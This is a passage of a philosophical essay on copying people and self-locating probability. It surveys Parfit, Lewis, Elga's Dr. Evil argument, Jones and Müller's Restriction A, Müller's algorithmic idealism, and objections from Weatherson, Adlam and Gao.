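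Infinite space has the same problem, because it contains infinitely many doubles of everyone. Tegmark acknowledges that a theory with many copies of the observer is testable only if it also specifies a measure over them. The hospital example makes choosing a measure look easier than it is, because its list of rooms is finite.

### Could a copy tell that her record was patternless?

A woman whose door number reads 0101010101… can see that her record has a pattern, but it is much harder to show that a record has none. Barrett and Huttegger asked what an ideal observer could learn about an endless series of quantum coin tosses if she could look up any result but had only an ordinary computer, however powerful. The same question arises for a copy in a hospital where the rounds of copying never end.

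Suppose a program examines an infinite sequence and reports that it is random. It must do so after reading a finite number of digits, say the first million. If we change every later digit to zero, the program will read the same million digits and give the same result, but the new sequence is not random. So no program can reliably recognise random sequences.

Barrett and Huttegger found a more surprising limit by comparing two strict definitions of randomness. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it is patternless in the sense defined earlier, meaning it passes every test a computer could carry out. It is *Schnorr random* if it passes a smaller family of tests, those for which a computer can also calculate what share of all sequences each stage excludes. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is also Schnorr random. Some sequences are only Schnorr random, but fair coin tosses have zero probability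 of producing one.

Barrett and Huttegger then imagine a law of nature under which the results of the tosses almost always form one of these rare sequences. The results would pass every test in the smaller family and would seem to have no pattern, but the tosses would not really be independent. No program could tell such a sequence from a Martin-Löf random one, because after the program gives its answer, we could replace the digits it hasn't read with digits from the other kind of sequence. Barrett and Huttegger conclude that the observer could never have any evidence that her results came from a genuinely random process, even if she had all the results.

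Barrett and Huttegger's conclusion depends on the observer's limited powers of calculation. The probabilities of all finite strings of results determine the probability of every infinite outcome, so a law that almost always produces the rare sequences must give some finite strings a different probability than fair tosses do. An observer who knew these probabilities could therefore collect evidence for or against the law. But it can be proved that no computer could calculate them, so this doesn't help the observer they have in mind.

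The observer can have excellent evidence against particular patterns. If 0 and 1 alternate for a thousand tosses, she should give up the idea that the tosses are independent, and if they don't, she can rule out strict alternation. The result shows only that she can never rule out every alternative to randomness. One response is to adopt Eagle's view that an event is random if the people trying to predict it can do no better than their theory's probabilities. On that view, physicists have plenty of evidence that quantum results are random. Barrett and Huttegger object that this makes randomness depend on what human beings happen to be able to predict, whereas quantum mechanics was supposed to describe the world.

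Unlike an observer who has only her results, a copy in the hospital can be nearly certain that her number is patternless before she opens the door, if she knows how the hospital works and accepts the indifference principle. But she can't learn from the number how the hospital works. She would expect a patternless number whether the doctors had made the copies, tossed a coin for each digit, or copied the digits of some point in the baker's square onto the only door in the building.

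## What a person about to be copied should expect

When the copies wake in identical rooms, the only thing they don't know is which room they are in, and they can find out by opening the door. Before the woman takes the sedative, she doesn't seem to be missing any information. She knows which person she is, because nobody else has her memories yet, and she may know where every atom in the hospital will be tomorrow. She will probably still want to know which room *she* will see, and philosophers disagree about whether that question has an answer.

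Part of the trouble is that the ordinary idea of being the same person breaks down here. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, call the woman Freya and paint the two rooms blue and green. Let F be Freya before the copying, and let B and G be the women who wake in the blue and green rooms. Both remember being Freya and both have her character. If both are Freya, then

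F = B and F = G, so B = G

But B and G are two women, who could meet for lunch and die in different years. Neither is a better candidate for being Freya than the other, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is.

### Four views of Freya's question

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Freya's question, "Which of them will be me?", is empty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose the machine had destroyed Freya's body and made only B. Freya would then have a successor with her memories, plans and affections, and Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival. Making G as well takes nothing away from B, so it can't turn survival into death. On his view, once Freya knows that two women will be related to her in this way, there is nothing more for her to learn about which of them she will be.

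David Lewis gave a different answer in a 1976 paper on survival and identity. He took a person to be a whole life, made up of momentary stages linked by memory and character. On this view, B and G were two people all along. Their lives share every stage up to the copying, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The proof that B = G then fails, because "Freya" never named just one person. The view also implies that the number of people in the hospital bed tonight depends on whether the machine works tomorrow. Lewis accepted this and said we ordinarily count people who share a stage as one.

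If there are two people in the bed, perhaps each can wonder which one she is. Lewis himself disagreed. In a 1983 postscript, he said that a single shared stage does the thinking for both, so before the split it can't have one hope about B and another about G. It can hope that *we* survive, but it can't single out either of them.

Simon Saunders and David Wallace disagreed with this view in a 2008 paper on Everett's quantum mechanics. They kept Lewis's overlapping lives but attributed each thought to a whole person rather than to a stage. When the woman in the bed thinks "I will see blue", two people are thinking it. One is right, the other is wrong, and neither knows which she is. Freya's uncertainty would then be real, and of the same kind as the ignorance of Lewis's two gods. But one of the gods could end his ignorance by looking down to see what sort of mountain he was on, whereas no observation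 before the split could help the two women, because they share every observation until then.

Saunders and Wallace were partly trying to interpret what people mean in a constantly branching world. If such people have always said "I don't know what I'll see" before a measurement, it is charitable to interpret their words so that they are true. This argument has less force for Freya, whose language developed among people who were never copied. Jones and Müller imagine a species that reproduces by splitting in two, and suggest that its language would have some way of handling the question.

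Hilary Greaves, also writing about Everett's theory, denied in 2004 that there is any uncertainty. On her view, Freya is certain that one successor will see blue and another will see green, and she has to decide how much weight to give to each successor's interests. Theodore Sider's account of persons leads to a similar result, since it makes "I will see blue" true if some suitable successor sees blue. "I will see green" is true for the same reason, so Freya has nothing left to find out.

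Greaves's view often leads to the same choices as real uncertainty. Suppose the doctors offer Freya either £100 for the woman in the blue room or £40 for each woman. If she gives the blue room a credence of one half, the first offer is worth £50 to her and the second £40. The figures are the same if she is certain she will be in both rooms and cares equally about both women. But her reasons for turning down the first offer would differ. She might dislike the risk if she is uncertain, or think it unfair to leave one woman with nothing if she is providing for both.

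Both women will be uncertain which room they are in when they wake, but whether there is any uncertainty before the copying seems to depend on what a person is. Suppose Freya knows that both women will give blue a credence of one half. A principle due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen says that people should already have the credence that they know they will reasonably have later, which suggests that Freya should be half confident of blue tonight. But the later credence answers the question "Where am I?", and tonight Freya knows that she is in a hospital bed. To carry the credence back, we have to turn "I am in the blue room" into "I will be in the blue room", and the meaning of that second sentence is in dispute.

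### Copying and merging

It may seem that Freya only has to wait. Tomorrow she will see a colour, and that will be the answer. The first of Jones and Müller's thought experiments is designed so that waiting doesn't help:

1. A machine copies Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room.
2. Each looks at the walls.
3. Both go back to sleep, and the machine erases their memories of the rooms.
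4. The machine merges them into one woman, who wakes in a third room.

By ordinary standards, this woman is Freya, because she remembers arriving at the laboratory and forgetting an hour doesn't make someone a different person. But if she asks what colour she saw, "blue", "green" and "both" are all defensible answers. A film of the whole experiment would show two women looking at two walls, and would not support one answer over the others.

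In an ordinary experiment, a physicist would represent the colour Freya sees with a variable and use a theory to calculate the probability of each value. When Freya is copied, classical physics supplies two variables, one for each resulting woman, and both have known values. It supplies no variable for the colour that *Freya* sees. If one person says Freya's private probability of seeing green is 0.9 and another says it is 0.2, repeating the experiment can't settle the disagreement. After 1,000 runs there will be 1,000 women in green rooms and 1,000 in blue ones, which is consistent with both claims.

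### Restriction A

Jones and Müller think that this is one case of a more general limit, which they call *Restriction A*. To see what it limits, suppose someone packs a left shoe and a right shoe at random into two boxes and posts one to Alice and the other to Bob. A *joint probability distribution* gives a probability for each combination of what Alice and Bob might see. Here it gives one half to "Alice left, Bob right", one half to "Alice right, Bob left", and zero to the other two combinations. Alice can work out her own chance of getting a left shoe by adding up the probabilities of the cases in which she gets one.

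A theory is subject to Restriction A if, for some experiments, it gives no joint distribution for what all the agents will observe, even when it describes the experiment completely. If only one agent is involved, the theory gives no probabilities for what she will observe. If there are several, it may give probabilities for what each of them will observe, but no single distribution from which all those probabilities follow.

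Jones and Müller claim only that classical physics as it stands has no rule that gives Freya her odds. Some future theory might include one. Her case resembles that of the ball on Norton's dome, where the laws also give no odds, but here the laws do fix everything that will happen to the two women.

Jones and Müller also argue that an otherwise complete theory can be subject to Restriction A only where no outsider could record what every agent observes. If an outsider could, she could repeat the experiment many times and count the results, and a theory that failed to predict her figures would be incomplete. They call this limit on what an outsider can record an epistemic horizon. It is a strange one, because the outsider can film both rooms. The only thing she cannot record is which film counts as Freya's experience, and Parfit would say there is no further fact there to record.

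### Two people and one coin

The second experiment shows what can go wrong when we add a rule to supply the missing odds. Freya and a man called Wigner go to sleep, and a machine copies them into, say, 1,000 identical laboratories. In each laboratory someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine makes a second copy of that laboratory's Freya, but not of its Wigner. Everyone then wakes and says how confident they are that their coin landed tails. They can't tell whether there is another Freya nearby.

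About 500 coins will land heads and 500 tails, so about 500 Wigners wake after each result. By the indifference principle, each Wigner should give tails a credence of one half. But about 1,000 Freyas wake after heads and only 500 after tails, so each Freya should give tails a credence of one third. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets for 66 cents that pay a dollar if the coin landed heads. If every Freya buys one, 1,000 of them gain 34 cents and 500 lose 66 cents, for a total profit of $10. If every Wigner buys one, they lose a total of $160.

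Jones and Müller then reduce the experiment to a single laboratory. They assume that if several copies are about to go through the same procedure independently, learning which copy you are should not change your predictions. So if Freya learns before the toss that she is in laboratory 7, she should still give tails a probability of one third. The other laboratories no longer affect her prediction, so it should be the same if laboratory 7 is the only one. If the machine would leave 99 Freyas after heads instead of two, her credence in tails should be one in a hundred, while Wigner's should still be one half.

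But there is only one coin, and Freya sees tails exactly when Wigner does. Any joint distribution must give the same probability to two events that always happen together, and one third is not one half. So no joint distribution can contain both Freya's odds and Wigner's. Jones and Müller put this as a theorem. The following three assumptions can't all be true:

- The indifference principle holds.
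- Learning which copy you are is irrelevant in the way just described.
- If you are certain that someone with the same information and the same theory is pretty sure of something, you may be pretty sure of it too.

The theorem is sound, but it is less clear that Freya should think a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet is more likely to land heads than tails. The bets don't show that she should. They make money because heads doubles the number of Freyas holding tickets. A bookmaker who sold Wigner a second ticket at the same price whenever the coin landed heads would lose money to him too, and Wigner would have no reason to change his mind about the coin. Greaves could say that Freya gives heads a probability of one half, as Wigner does, and buys the ticket because she has two successors to provide for if the coin lands heads.

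Jones and Müller point out that the conflict looks milder if each person asks, "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" That seems right, because Freya and Wigner are then asking different questions. But Freya's question, about her own future, is the one Parfit thought empty.

### The sealed laboratory

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend measuring a particle inside a closed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, but an outsider who applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory describes it as a combination of both possible results. In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved a theorem about an extended version of this experiment, and Jones and Müller regard it as a dramatic case of Restriction A.

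In a simple form of the experiment, Charlie, the friend, measures one of a pair of entangled particles, and Bob measures the other far away. Alice stands outside Charlie's laboratory. She either opens the door and asks him what he saw, or reverses everything that has happened inside, which erases his result, and then measures the particle herself in another way. If Charlie's result was a single fact for everybody, choices made far away don't affect results here, and the experimenters' choices are independent of what happened earlier, then Alice's and Bob's results must obey certain inequalities. Quantum mechanics predicts that the results will sometimes violate these inequalities.

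Anyone who keeps the last two assumptions must therefore give up the first, and then there is no joint distribution for what Alice, Bob and Charlie all see. The same would be true under any later theory that made the same predictions. Others can keep the first assumption by giving up a different one, as Bohmian mechanics does by letting distant events affect how particles move here. Bong and colleagues also observed a violation in an experiment, but they used the path of a single photon as the friend, and a photon hardly counts as an agent.

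Alice's reversal does to Charlie's result what merging does to Freya's memory of the colour. The three experiments differ in how much the theory still tells each person:

| Experiment | Does each person get odds? | Is there a joint distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and merging, in classical physics | Freya gets none | None supplied |
| Second Freya after heads, with the first two assumptions of Jones and Müller's theorem added | Yes | Impossible |
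| Sealed laboratory, in quantum mechanics | Yes, from the Born rule | Impossible, if distant choices have no effect here and the experimenters' choices are independent |

Jones and Müller expect the classical experiments to become possible long before the quantum one. Both kinds would need a mind that runs as a program. By one estimate, a quantum computer would take about 10¹⁰ seconds (roughly 300 years) to run one second of human thought. Copying and merging a program on an ordinary computer would make it run not much more than a hundred times slower.

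### A theory of what happens next

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain, destroying it in the process, and run the result on a computer. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, who believes that physical facts are the only facts, laughs and calls this a non-question, since the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a program later.

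The doctor's answer is close to Parfit's, though Parfit would have been kinder about it. Müller finds it absurd. The patient is about to undergo an experiment, he will have some experience or other as a result, and in Müller's view something must determine what it is. (Someone who agrees with Parfit would reply that this takes for granted that there is one thing that happens to *him*.) Müller therefore proposes to take "What will I observe next?" as the basic question of physics, ahead of any question about what the world contains. The proposal, *algorithmic idealism*, has two postulates:

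1. **Self states.** At each moment a person is a certain abstract pattern, a *self state*, which determines everything there is to say about her past and future.
2. **State change.** A person in self state x will next be in some other self state y. Which one it will be is random for her, and the odds are those that an ideal method of predicting the future from past regularities would give.

A self state includes unconscious memories as well as current experience, but not a location. Many bodies in many places might realise Freya's pattern, but it is a mistake to think that she is one of these bodies and just doesn't know which. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare this to thinking that the number five is really the number of fingers on one particular hand.

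On this view, there is no self-locating uncertainty, because there is no location to be ignorant of. Which state comes next is instead a matter of chance. In Bohmian mechanics, an electron has a position that the experimenter doesn't know, but here no hidden fact decides the next state, so even someone who knew Freya's self state perfectly could only give odds. Müller regards these odds as objective, meaning that they are what Freya *should* expect, whatever she does expect. The theory treats first-person chance as fundamental and has to recover the external world.

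### Odds from short programs

To calculate odds, Müller uses a preliminary version of the theory called the *bit model*, in which a self state is a string of binary digits and each new observation adds one digit. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each digit. The *algorithmic probability* M(x) is the probability that its output will begin with the string x. A particular ten-digit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and a particular hundred-digit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so strings that short programs can produce are much more probable than others. A person in state x will next observe the digit b with probability

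P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where xb is the string x followed by b. If x is a run of n ones, the chance that the next digit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most values of n. After a thousand ones, a person should be nearly certain of another.

The formula can reproduce ordinary physics because of a theorem about Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses the same odds. If some process generates the digits with probabilities that a computer could calculate, the formula's predictions will almost certainly converge on those probabilities as the digits accumulate, even though the formula contains no information about the process. An observer with a long, detailed past who seems to live in a lawful world can therefore expect the laws to continue.

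Müller also proved a converse. Suppose the formula itself determines what a person sees. For any set of probabilities that a computer could calculate, her odds have a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ of eventually settling on those probabilities, where K is the length of the shortest program that calculates them. If they do, she will seem to live in a world governed by those probabilities. Simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

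### What algorithmic idealism predicts for copying

If Freya is about to wake in a blue or a green room, and the two experiences continue her past about equally simply, her chance of each is about one half. McQueen and Müller give this answer for a person whose two brain hemispheres go on to live in separate bodies. The theory gives no exact figure because M depends on which universal computer one chooses, and Müller counts as predictions only claims that hold for every choice. Those claims mostly concern long strings, so the theory makes few definite predictions about a single act of copying.

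Algorithmic idealism makes a clearer prediction about the number of bodies, which is that three bodies realising the same pattern count for no more than one. The indifference principle, by contrast, favours 1 when three copies wake to a 1 for every one that wakes to a 0. Algorithmic idealism can also handle infinitely many copies, because its odds are based on short programs, and these unequal odds can be spread over an endless list.

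The prediction about orderly records is more surprising. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person's self state contained only the digits on her door, and that after a thousand rounds of copying they were all zeros. The indifference principle makes 0 and 1 equally likely as her next digit, but Müller's formula makes another 0 almost certain. There is even a positive chance that she will see zeros forever, although the probability of this is zero for endless coin tosses. There is also a positive chance that her odds will settle at one half and her record will look like coin tosses. So every observation in this theory is a matter of chance, but a person's record may well have a very simple pattern.

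The theory has even odder consequences for simulations. Suppose a computer simulates a simple world containing a woman called Charlie, without outside interference, and then someone switches the computer off. The odds of what Charlie experiences next depend only on her self state, so Müller concludes that she will go on experiencing her world. If the programmer instead puts a giant pink rabbit next to her house, the figure on the screen will be astonished, but Charlie herself will probably never see a rabbit. Müller calls the astonished figure a *changeling*, a real observer whom Charlie had very little chance of becoming.

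### Objections to algorithmic idealism

McQueen and Müller's 2026 paper is an adversarial collaboration, meant to find out exactly where the two disagree. McQueen believes in an external physical world and asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities *of*. If they are chances that a self will move from one state to another, then selves exist in addition to the states they occupy. When a person splits in two, her self must go one way or the other, and one of the two resulting people will have no self. If selves are instead just convenient bundles of states, something has to tie the states together. In Parfit's theory, continuity in the physical world helps to do this, but Müller's states are not in a world. For example, there is a state in which you read the next sentence and one in which you read this one again, and nothing makes either of them your future.

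Müller replies that the theory doesn't need selves. If a machine copies Alice repeatedly until there are 2ⁿ people, all of them are equally conscious, because consciousness is a property of a state. The formula tells Alice what to expect, and Müller thinks this is enough, much as physicists use the Born rule successfully without agreeing on what quantum probabilities are. Some of the 2ⁿ people will have records that make the formula look wrong, but Alice is very unlikely to end up as one of them, and any theory of probability will seem wrong to a few unlucky people.

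The comparison with the Born rule helps less than Müller suggests. Physicists can ignore the question of what quantum probabilities are because they can count results and compare them. Alice's successors can compare results too, but together they have every possible record, whatever her odds were. Alice's case also differs from a lottery, where a given ticket is unlikely to win because only one does. All 2ⁿ successors exist, and saying that she is unlikely to "end up as" some of them uses the notion that McQueen asked Müller to explain. Müller accepts that the notion can't be defined in other terms. Readers who share McQueen's doubts will think this restates the problem, but it won't bother those who think the dying patient asked a perfectly good question.

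McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains, which form from the random motion of particles, complete with false memories. Müller holds that nobody should expect to have the experiences of one, however many there are, because a sudden burst of chaos would not be a simple continuation of an orderly past. McQueen points out that a self state includes unconscious information. An insect near the edge of a table may carry traces of the edge in its nervous system without being aware of it, so its fall is predictable from its state. McQueen suggests that a Boltzmann brain could likewise carry traces of the chaos around it. Müller answers that the contents of nearly all such brains are unrelated to their surroundings and so can't help predict them. This seems a good answer for typical cases, although there may still be a few states from which the brain's own destruction could be predicted.

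The bit model also can't describe the merging in Jones and Müller's own first experiment. In the model, observations only ever add digits, so nobody forgets anything and each state has exactly one possible predecessor. But merging makes both copies forget what they saw, and the woman who wakes in the third room has two predecessors. Müller says that the lack of forgetting is an unrealistic by-product of the mathematics, and he is working on a version that allows it. Until there is one, we can use algorithmic idealism to work out roughly what Freya should expect when the machine copies her, but not what she should expect when it merges the copies.

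## Whether reason fixes the odds of being one copy or another

Philosophers disagree about whether Freya has anything to wonder about before the machine copies her. Afterwards, neither woman knows which room she is in, unless Müller is right that she has no location to be ignorant of. The remaining question is whether reason requires her to be equally confident of being in either room, as the argument from copying to apparent randomness assumes.

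### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga gives the best-known argument for the indifference principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has built an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

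Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and so he should surrender. Dr. Evil might think that he is safe on the moon and that the duplicate's troubles are not his, but the duplicate, who is about to suffer for it, is having the same thought.

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, and people should normally trust their memories. Elga answers this objection with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes with no memory of an earlier waking, he has no reason to think it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either. Likewise, Dr. Evil would have the same memories if he were the duplicate.

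This only shows that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To get to exactly one half, Elga turns to a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and in the morning both men wake with the same experiences. Al knows the plan in advance. Nothing in this story has a known probability, so Elga adds something that does. While Al sleeps, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Elga then makes three claims about Al when he wakes:

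1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent. He knew the chance before he went to sleep, and he has learned nothing about the toss since.
2. If he found out that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because the duplication happens in the same way after either result.
3. Suppose he found out instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

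Let a, b, c and d be his credences in the four possibilities:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | b |
| Tails | c | d |

The three claims then become

a + b = 0.1, a/(a + c) = 0.1, a/(a + d) = 0.1

The last two equations can both hold only if c = d. Since c + d = 0.9, c and d are each 0.45, so a and b are each 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore a + c = 0.5. The coin had no effect on the duplication, so he should have the same credence if nobody tosses a coin.

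The claim about "heads and Al, or tails and the duplicate" is the one that needs defending. To defend it, Elga changes the ending so that only one man wakes. After heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He also knew beforehand that somebody would wake with these experiences after either result, so waking gives him no evidence about the coin. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and over many such experiments nine out of ten of the men who woke would be wrong.

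Elga extends the argument to people who are also unsure about many other things, and to people like O'Leary who are unsure of the time. The argument covers only people in the same world, so it doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that she is a lone brain in a vat in a different world.

### Does the coin settle it?

It seems right that a man who is the only one to wake should give heads 10 per cent, but that credence may not carry over to the case where both men wake. Suppose that when both wake, Al is 70 per cent confident that he is Al, for no particular reason. His credence in "heads and Al" is then 0.07 and in "tails and the duplicate" 0.27. If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise to 0.07/0.34, or about 21 per cent. He could also give heads 21 per cent when only one man wakes. Al wakes only after heads, and he thinks he is more likely to be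 Al, so he can treat being awake as evidence for heads. To reply that waking is no evidence seems to assume that he was equally likely to be either man, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Elga partly anticipates this with a delayed version. Both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide which of them goes into a coma. A man who is still awake after that has learned exactly what the controversial claim requires. The delay could be cut to thirty seconds or to nothing, and it would be strange if the right credence jumped when the delay reached zero. The biased man can avoid a jump only by sticking to 21 per cent even when only one man wakes, though only a tenth of the men who wake this way do so after heads. So the argument isn't a proof, but it makes it awkward to hold consistently that one is more likely to be Al.

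### Equal ignorance without equal odds

Al could also have no preference and still not settle on one half. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) relies on the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player facing a fair wheel has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, so she is dealing with risk. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign any exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century, so that is a case of uncertainty. Weatherson thinks that Al's question about himself also involves uncertainty, and that the indifference principle wrongly treats it as a case of risk.

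A range of credences can represent such a state of mind. Al's credence that he is Al might be the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, and his credence that he is the duplicate might be the same range. He then treats the two possibilities alike without committing to a single number.

Weatherson also rejects the 10 per cent credence when only one man wakes. Al has no evidence that waking is relevant to the coin, but this isn't the same as having evidence that it is irrelevant. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. She is sure that the chance of his having rolled a 2 is one in six, until she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, when Al wakes he learns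 that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads becomes as vague as his credence that he is Al.

The comparison between Jane and Al is weaker than it looks. Mack has a party only when his roll matches the winner, so if horse 2 nearly always wins, most of his parties will follow a 2. Jane's party is therefore evidence about the die, though she can't tell how strong. In Al's case, somebody wakes after every toss, and one in ten of these people wakes after heads, whatever the facts he doesn't know turn out to be. Weatherson could reply that Al has learned that he himself woke, not just that someone did, but then it would help to know what the extra information is.

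Weatherson has a better objection to the principle itself. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal copies of a woman, Morgan, and writes each copy's serial number on her left leg in invisible ink, starting from 0. Every fifty years he wipes each copy's memory and writes on her right leg how many times he has done so. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right. Suppose the left number is 57. Only 58 possible right numbers are no larger than that, and infinitely many are larger, so by indifference she should be certain that the right number is larger. But if the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers are smaller, so she should be certain that the left number is at least as large. The same reasoning works for any other number on either leg, so indifference makes her certain of both contradictory answers before she has looked at either leg.

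A supporter of indifference can escape by giving up the rule that if you would be certain of something whichever number you found, you should be certain of it now, but Weatherson finds that rule more plausible than indifference. The problem also arises without an actual infinity of copies. Suppose Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands 6. Otherwise he lets him go, makes two duplicates, and rolls once for both of them. He tortures both on a 6 and makes two duplicates of each on anything else, and so on. Every man has a one-in-six chance of being tortured. But the share of men tortured is one out of one if the game ends after one roll, two out of three after two rolls, and four out of seven after three, and it is always more than half. By indifference, Odysseus should think that he will probably be tortured whatever the total number of men, and that he probably won't be whatever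 his own number is. These two answers can conflict because the game could go on for ever, even though the probability of that is zero.

### Pure and superficial ignorance

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) separates two kinds of ignorance that people usually treat together. Someone who sleeps without an alarm and wakes in the dark doesn't know what time it is. But in any one possible world she woke at one particular time that morning, so her ignorance is about which world is actual. Her body determined when she woke, and a doctor who had studied her sleep could share her uncertainty and give sensible odds. Adlam calls this *superficially* self-locating, meaning that it is ordinary uncertainty that happens to be expressed with the word "now".

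Dr. Evil's ignorance is *pure*. He and his duplicate exist in the same world, and like Lewis's two gods, he may know everything about that world and still not know which of the two he is. No outsider can share his uncertainty. She could ask whether the man on the moon is on the moon, but she already knows the answer. The Force only built a duplicate, and no process put Dr. Evil in one body rather than the other.

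A small change can turn ignorance about which copy one is into ordinary ignorance about the world. Adlam imagines two copies of a woman who wake with dyed hair, one blue and one green. If they feel exactly alike, each one's ignorance of her hair colour is purely ignorance about which copy she is. But if one woman's eyes sting, and she knows that only one of the dyes stings but not which, she is ignorant of an ordinary fact about the dyes.

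Adlam argues that nothing in reason fixes the odds in pure cases, mainly by comparing them with ordinary cases. Suppose you drop a needle onto floorboards and want the probability that it crosses a crack. You could treat all angles as equally likely, or all vertical distances between the needle's two ends, and you would get different answers. Most people drop needles without aiming, so treating all angles alike gives good predictions, but it wouldn't if they aimed at the cracks. An even division works when it matches the process that produces the result, as it does with a fair die but not with a loaded one. A pure case has no such process. You could divide credence equally by person, but you could also divide it equally by kilogram of person.

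Adlam answers the objection that people who ignore indifference will lose bets with an example in which the best bet depends on what the bettors care about. Five copies of one person spend a year in a coma. The doctors assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, before she can see how heavy she is, each bets on her number. They are all in the same state, so they all make the same bet. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, since two of the five will win. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her weight, on the principle that more is better, and their weights end up in the same ratio as the numbers. Then they should all bet on 10, because the copy with that number has more than half the total weight.

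In general, if c₁, c₂ and so on are the amounts by which the copies care about each one's winnings, they do best by betting as if the probability of being copy i were

pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

So what they care about completely determines their odds, and no experiment could correct those odds. You can't learn how an ordinary coin will land by deciding what you care about. Greaves treated Freya's odds before the copying as a measure of care, and Adlam extends the idea to people who have already been copied.

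Accuracy may be a better guide than money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a woman whose memory is reset, so that she wakes on Monday and on Tuesday in the same state of mind. If she plans to wake up sure that it is Monday, she will be very accurate on Monday and very inaccurate on Tuesday, and Schwarz argues that she should plan to be indifferent. We can work this out for two copies. Let p be the credence that each gives to being the one in the blue room. If we measure a person's error by the squared distance between her credence and the truth, the total error is

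(1 − p)² + p²

and it is smallest when p is one half. But the sum counts both women's errors equally. If the blue woman's error has weight w and the green woman's has weight 1 − w, the best value is p = w, so the credence follows from the weights just as it did with the bets. Still, it is much harder to think of a reason for caring less about one woman's accuracy than for caring less about her winnings, and Adlam accepts that the aim of believing truly may leave people less freedom. This seems to be the best case for even odds, though it is a case for a policy that two people share.

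Another objection is that if I can be sure I am not a simulation when nobody who shares my experience is one, I should be nearly sure when only one in a thousand such people is. Adlam replies that my certainty in the first case rests on ordinary knowledge that experiences like mine don't occur in simulations. Even one simulation with my experience makes that false, so there is no gradual transition between the two cases. This reply is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that nothing changes between one simulation in a thousand and 999 in a thousand.

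If Adlam is right, the copying argument's claims about what is on the doors still hold, but its indifference principle does not. A patient can wake up convinced that her own door has ten zeros on it, or expecting a patternless number, without breaking any rule of reason, provided her credences add up to 1.

Drawing the line where Adlam does raises a difficulty. Suppose each of the two women wakes and tosses a coin fifty times. They will almost certainly get different sequences. Each can then ask in which room the sequence she has just seen came up. This is an ordinary question about coins and rooms, and the answer is one half for each room. So reason seems to permit any odds before the tosses and require even odds afterwards, though the tosses have nothing to do with the rooms. Elga would take this as a sign that the odds were even all along. In practice, copies would soon differ in thousands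 of small ways without tossing anything, so pure cases may be rare.

### "I" is not a random sample

Adlam holds that any odds are acceptable, while Gao (2018), in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, holds that there are no odds. Gao argues that from the first-person perspective, I know which person I am without needing any description of that person, and there is no reason why I am this one. From an outside perspective, nobody in a group of copies is special, and it makes sense to treat them as a group. The question "What is the probability that I am the copy on the left?" combines the group from the outside perspective with the "I" from the first-person perspective, and Gao thinks it therefore has no answer. In *Why am I Me?*, Gao calls it an unsupported assumption to treat "I" as if it were picked at random from a set of people.

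*The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, which Gao posted on the forum LessWrong as dadadarren (2022), compares two machines. One creates a person in each of 100 rooms. The other creates 100 people together and then assigns them to the rooms by lot. With the lottery, each person has a one per cent chance of being in room 53, because a random event happened to someone who already existed. According to Gao, "the probability that I am in room 53" has no value for people created in their rooms.

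The boundary between the two machines is not very clear. The commenter benjamincosman described several intermediate machines, including one that lists 100 sets of characteristics, shuffles the list, and creates the people in the shuffled order. dadadarren replied that the answer depends on whether an entry on a list can already be a particular person, and doubted that this has a solid answer. But the occupants of the rooms would notice no difference between any of these machines, so it is uncomfortable that they should have odds with some machines and not with others.

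### Repeated copying and bets

Repeated copying seems to give such odds a meaning. Suppose a machine splits everyone into two copies, L and R, in each of 1,000 rounds. As in the hospital, nearly everyone at the end will remember being L in about half the rounds. We would say a coin with that record had an even chance of landing either way.

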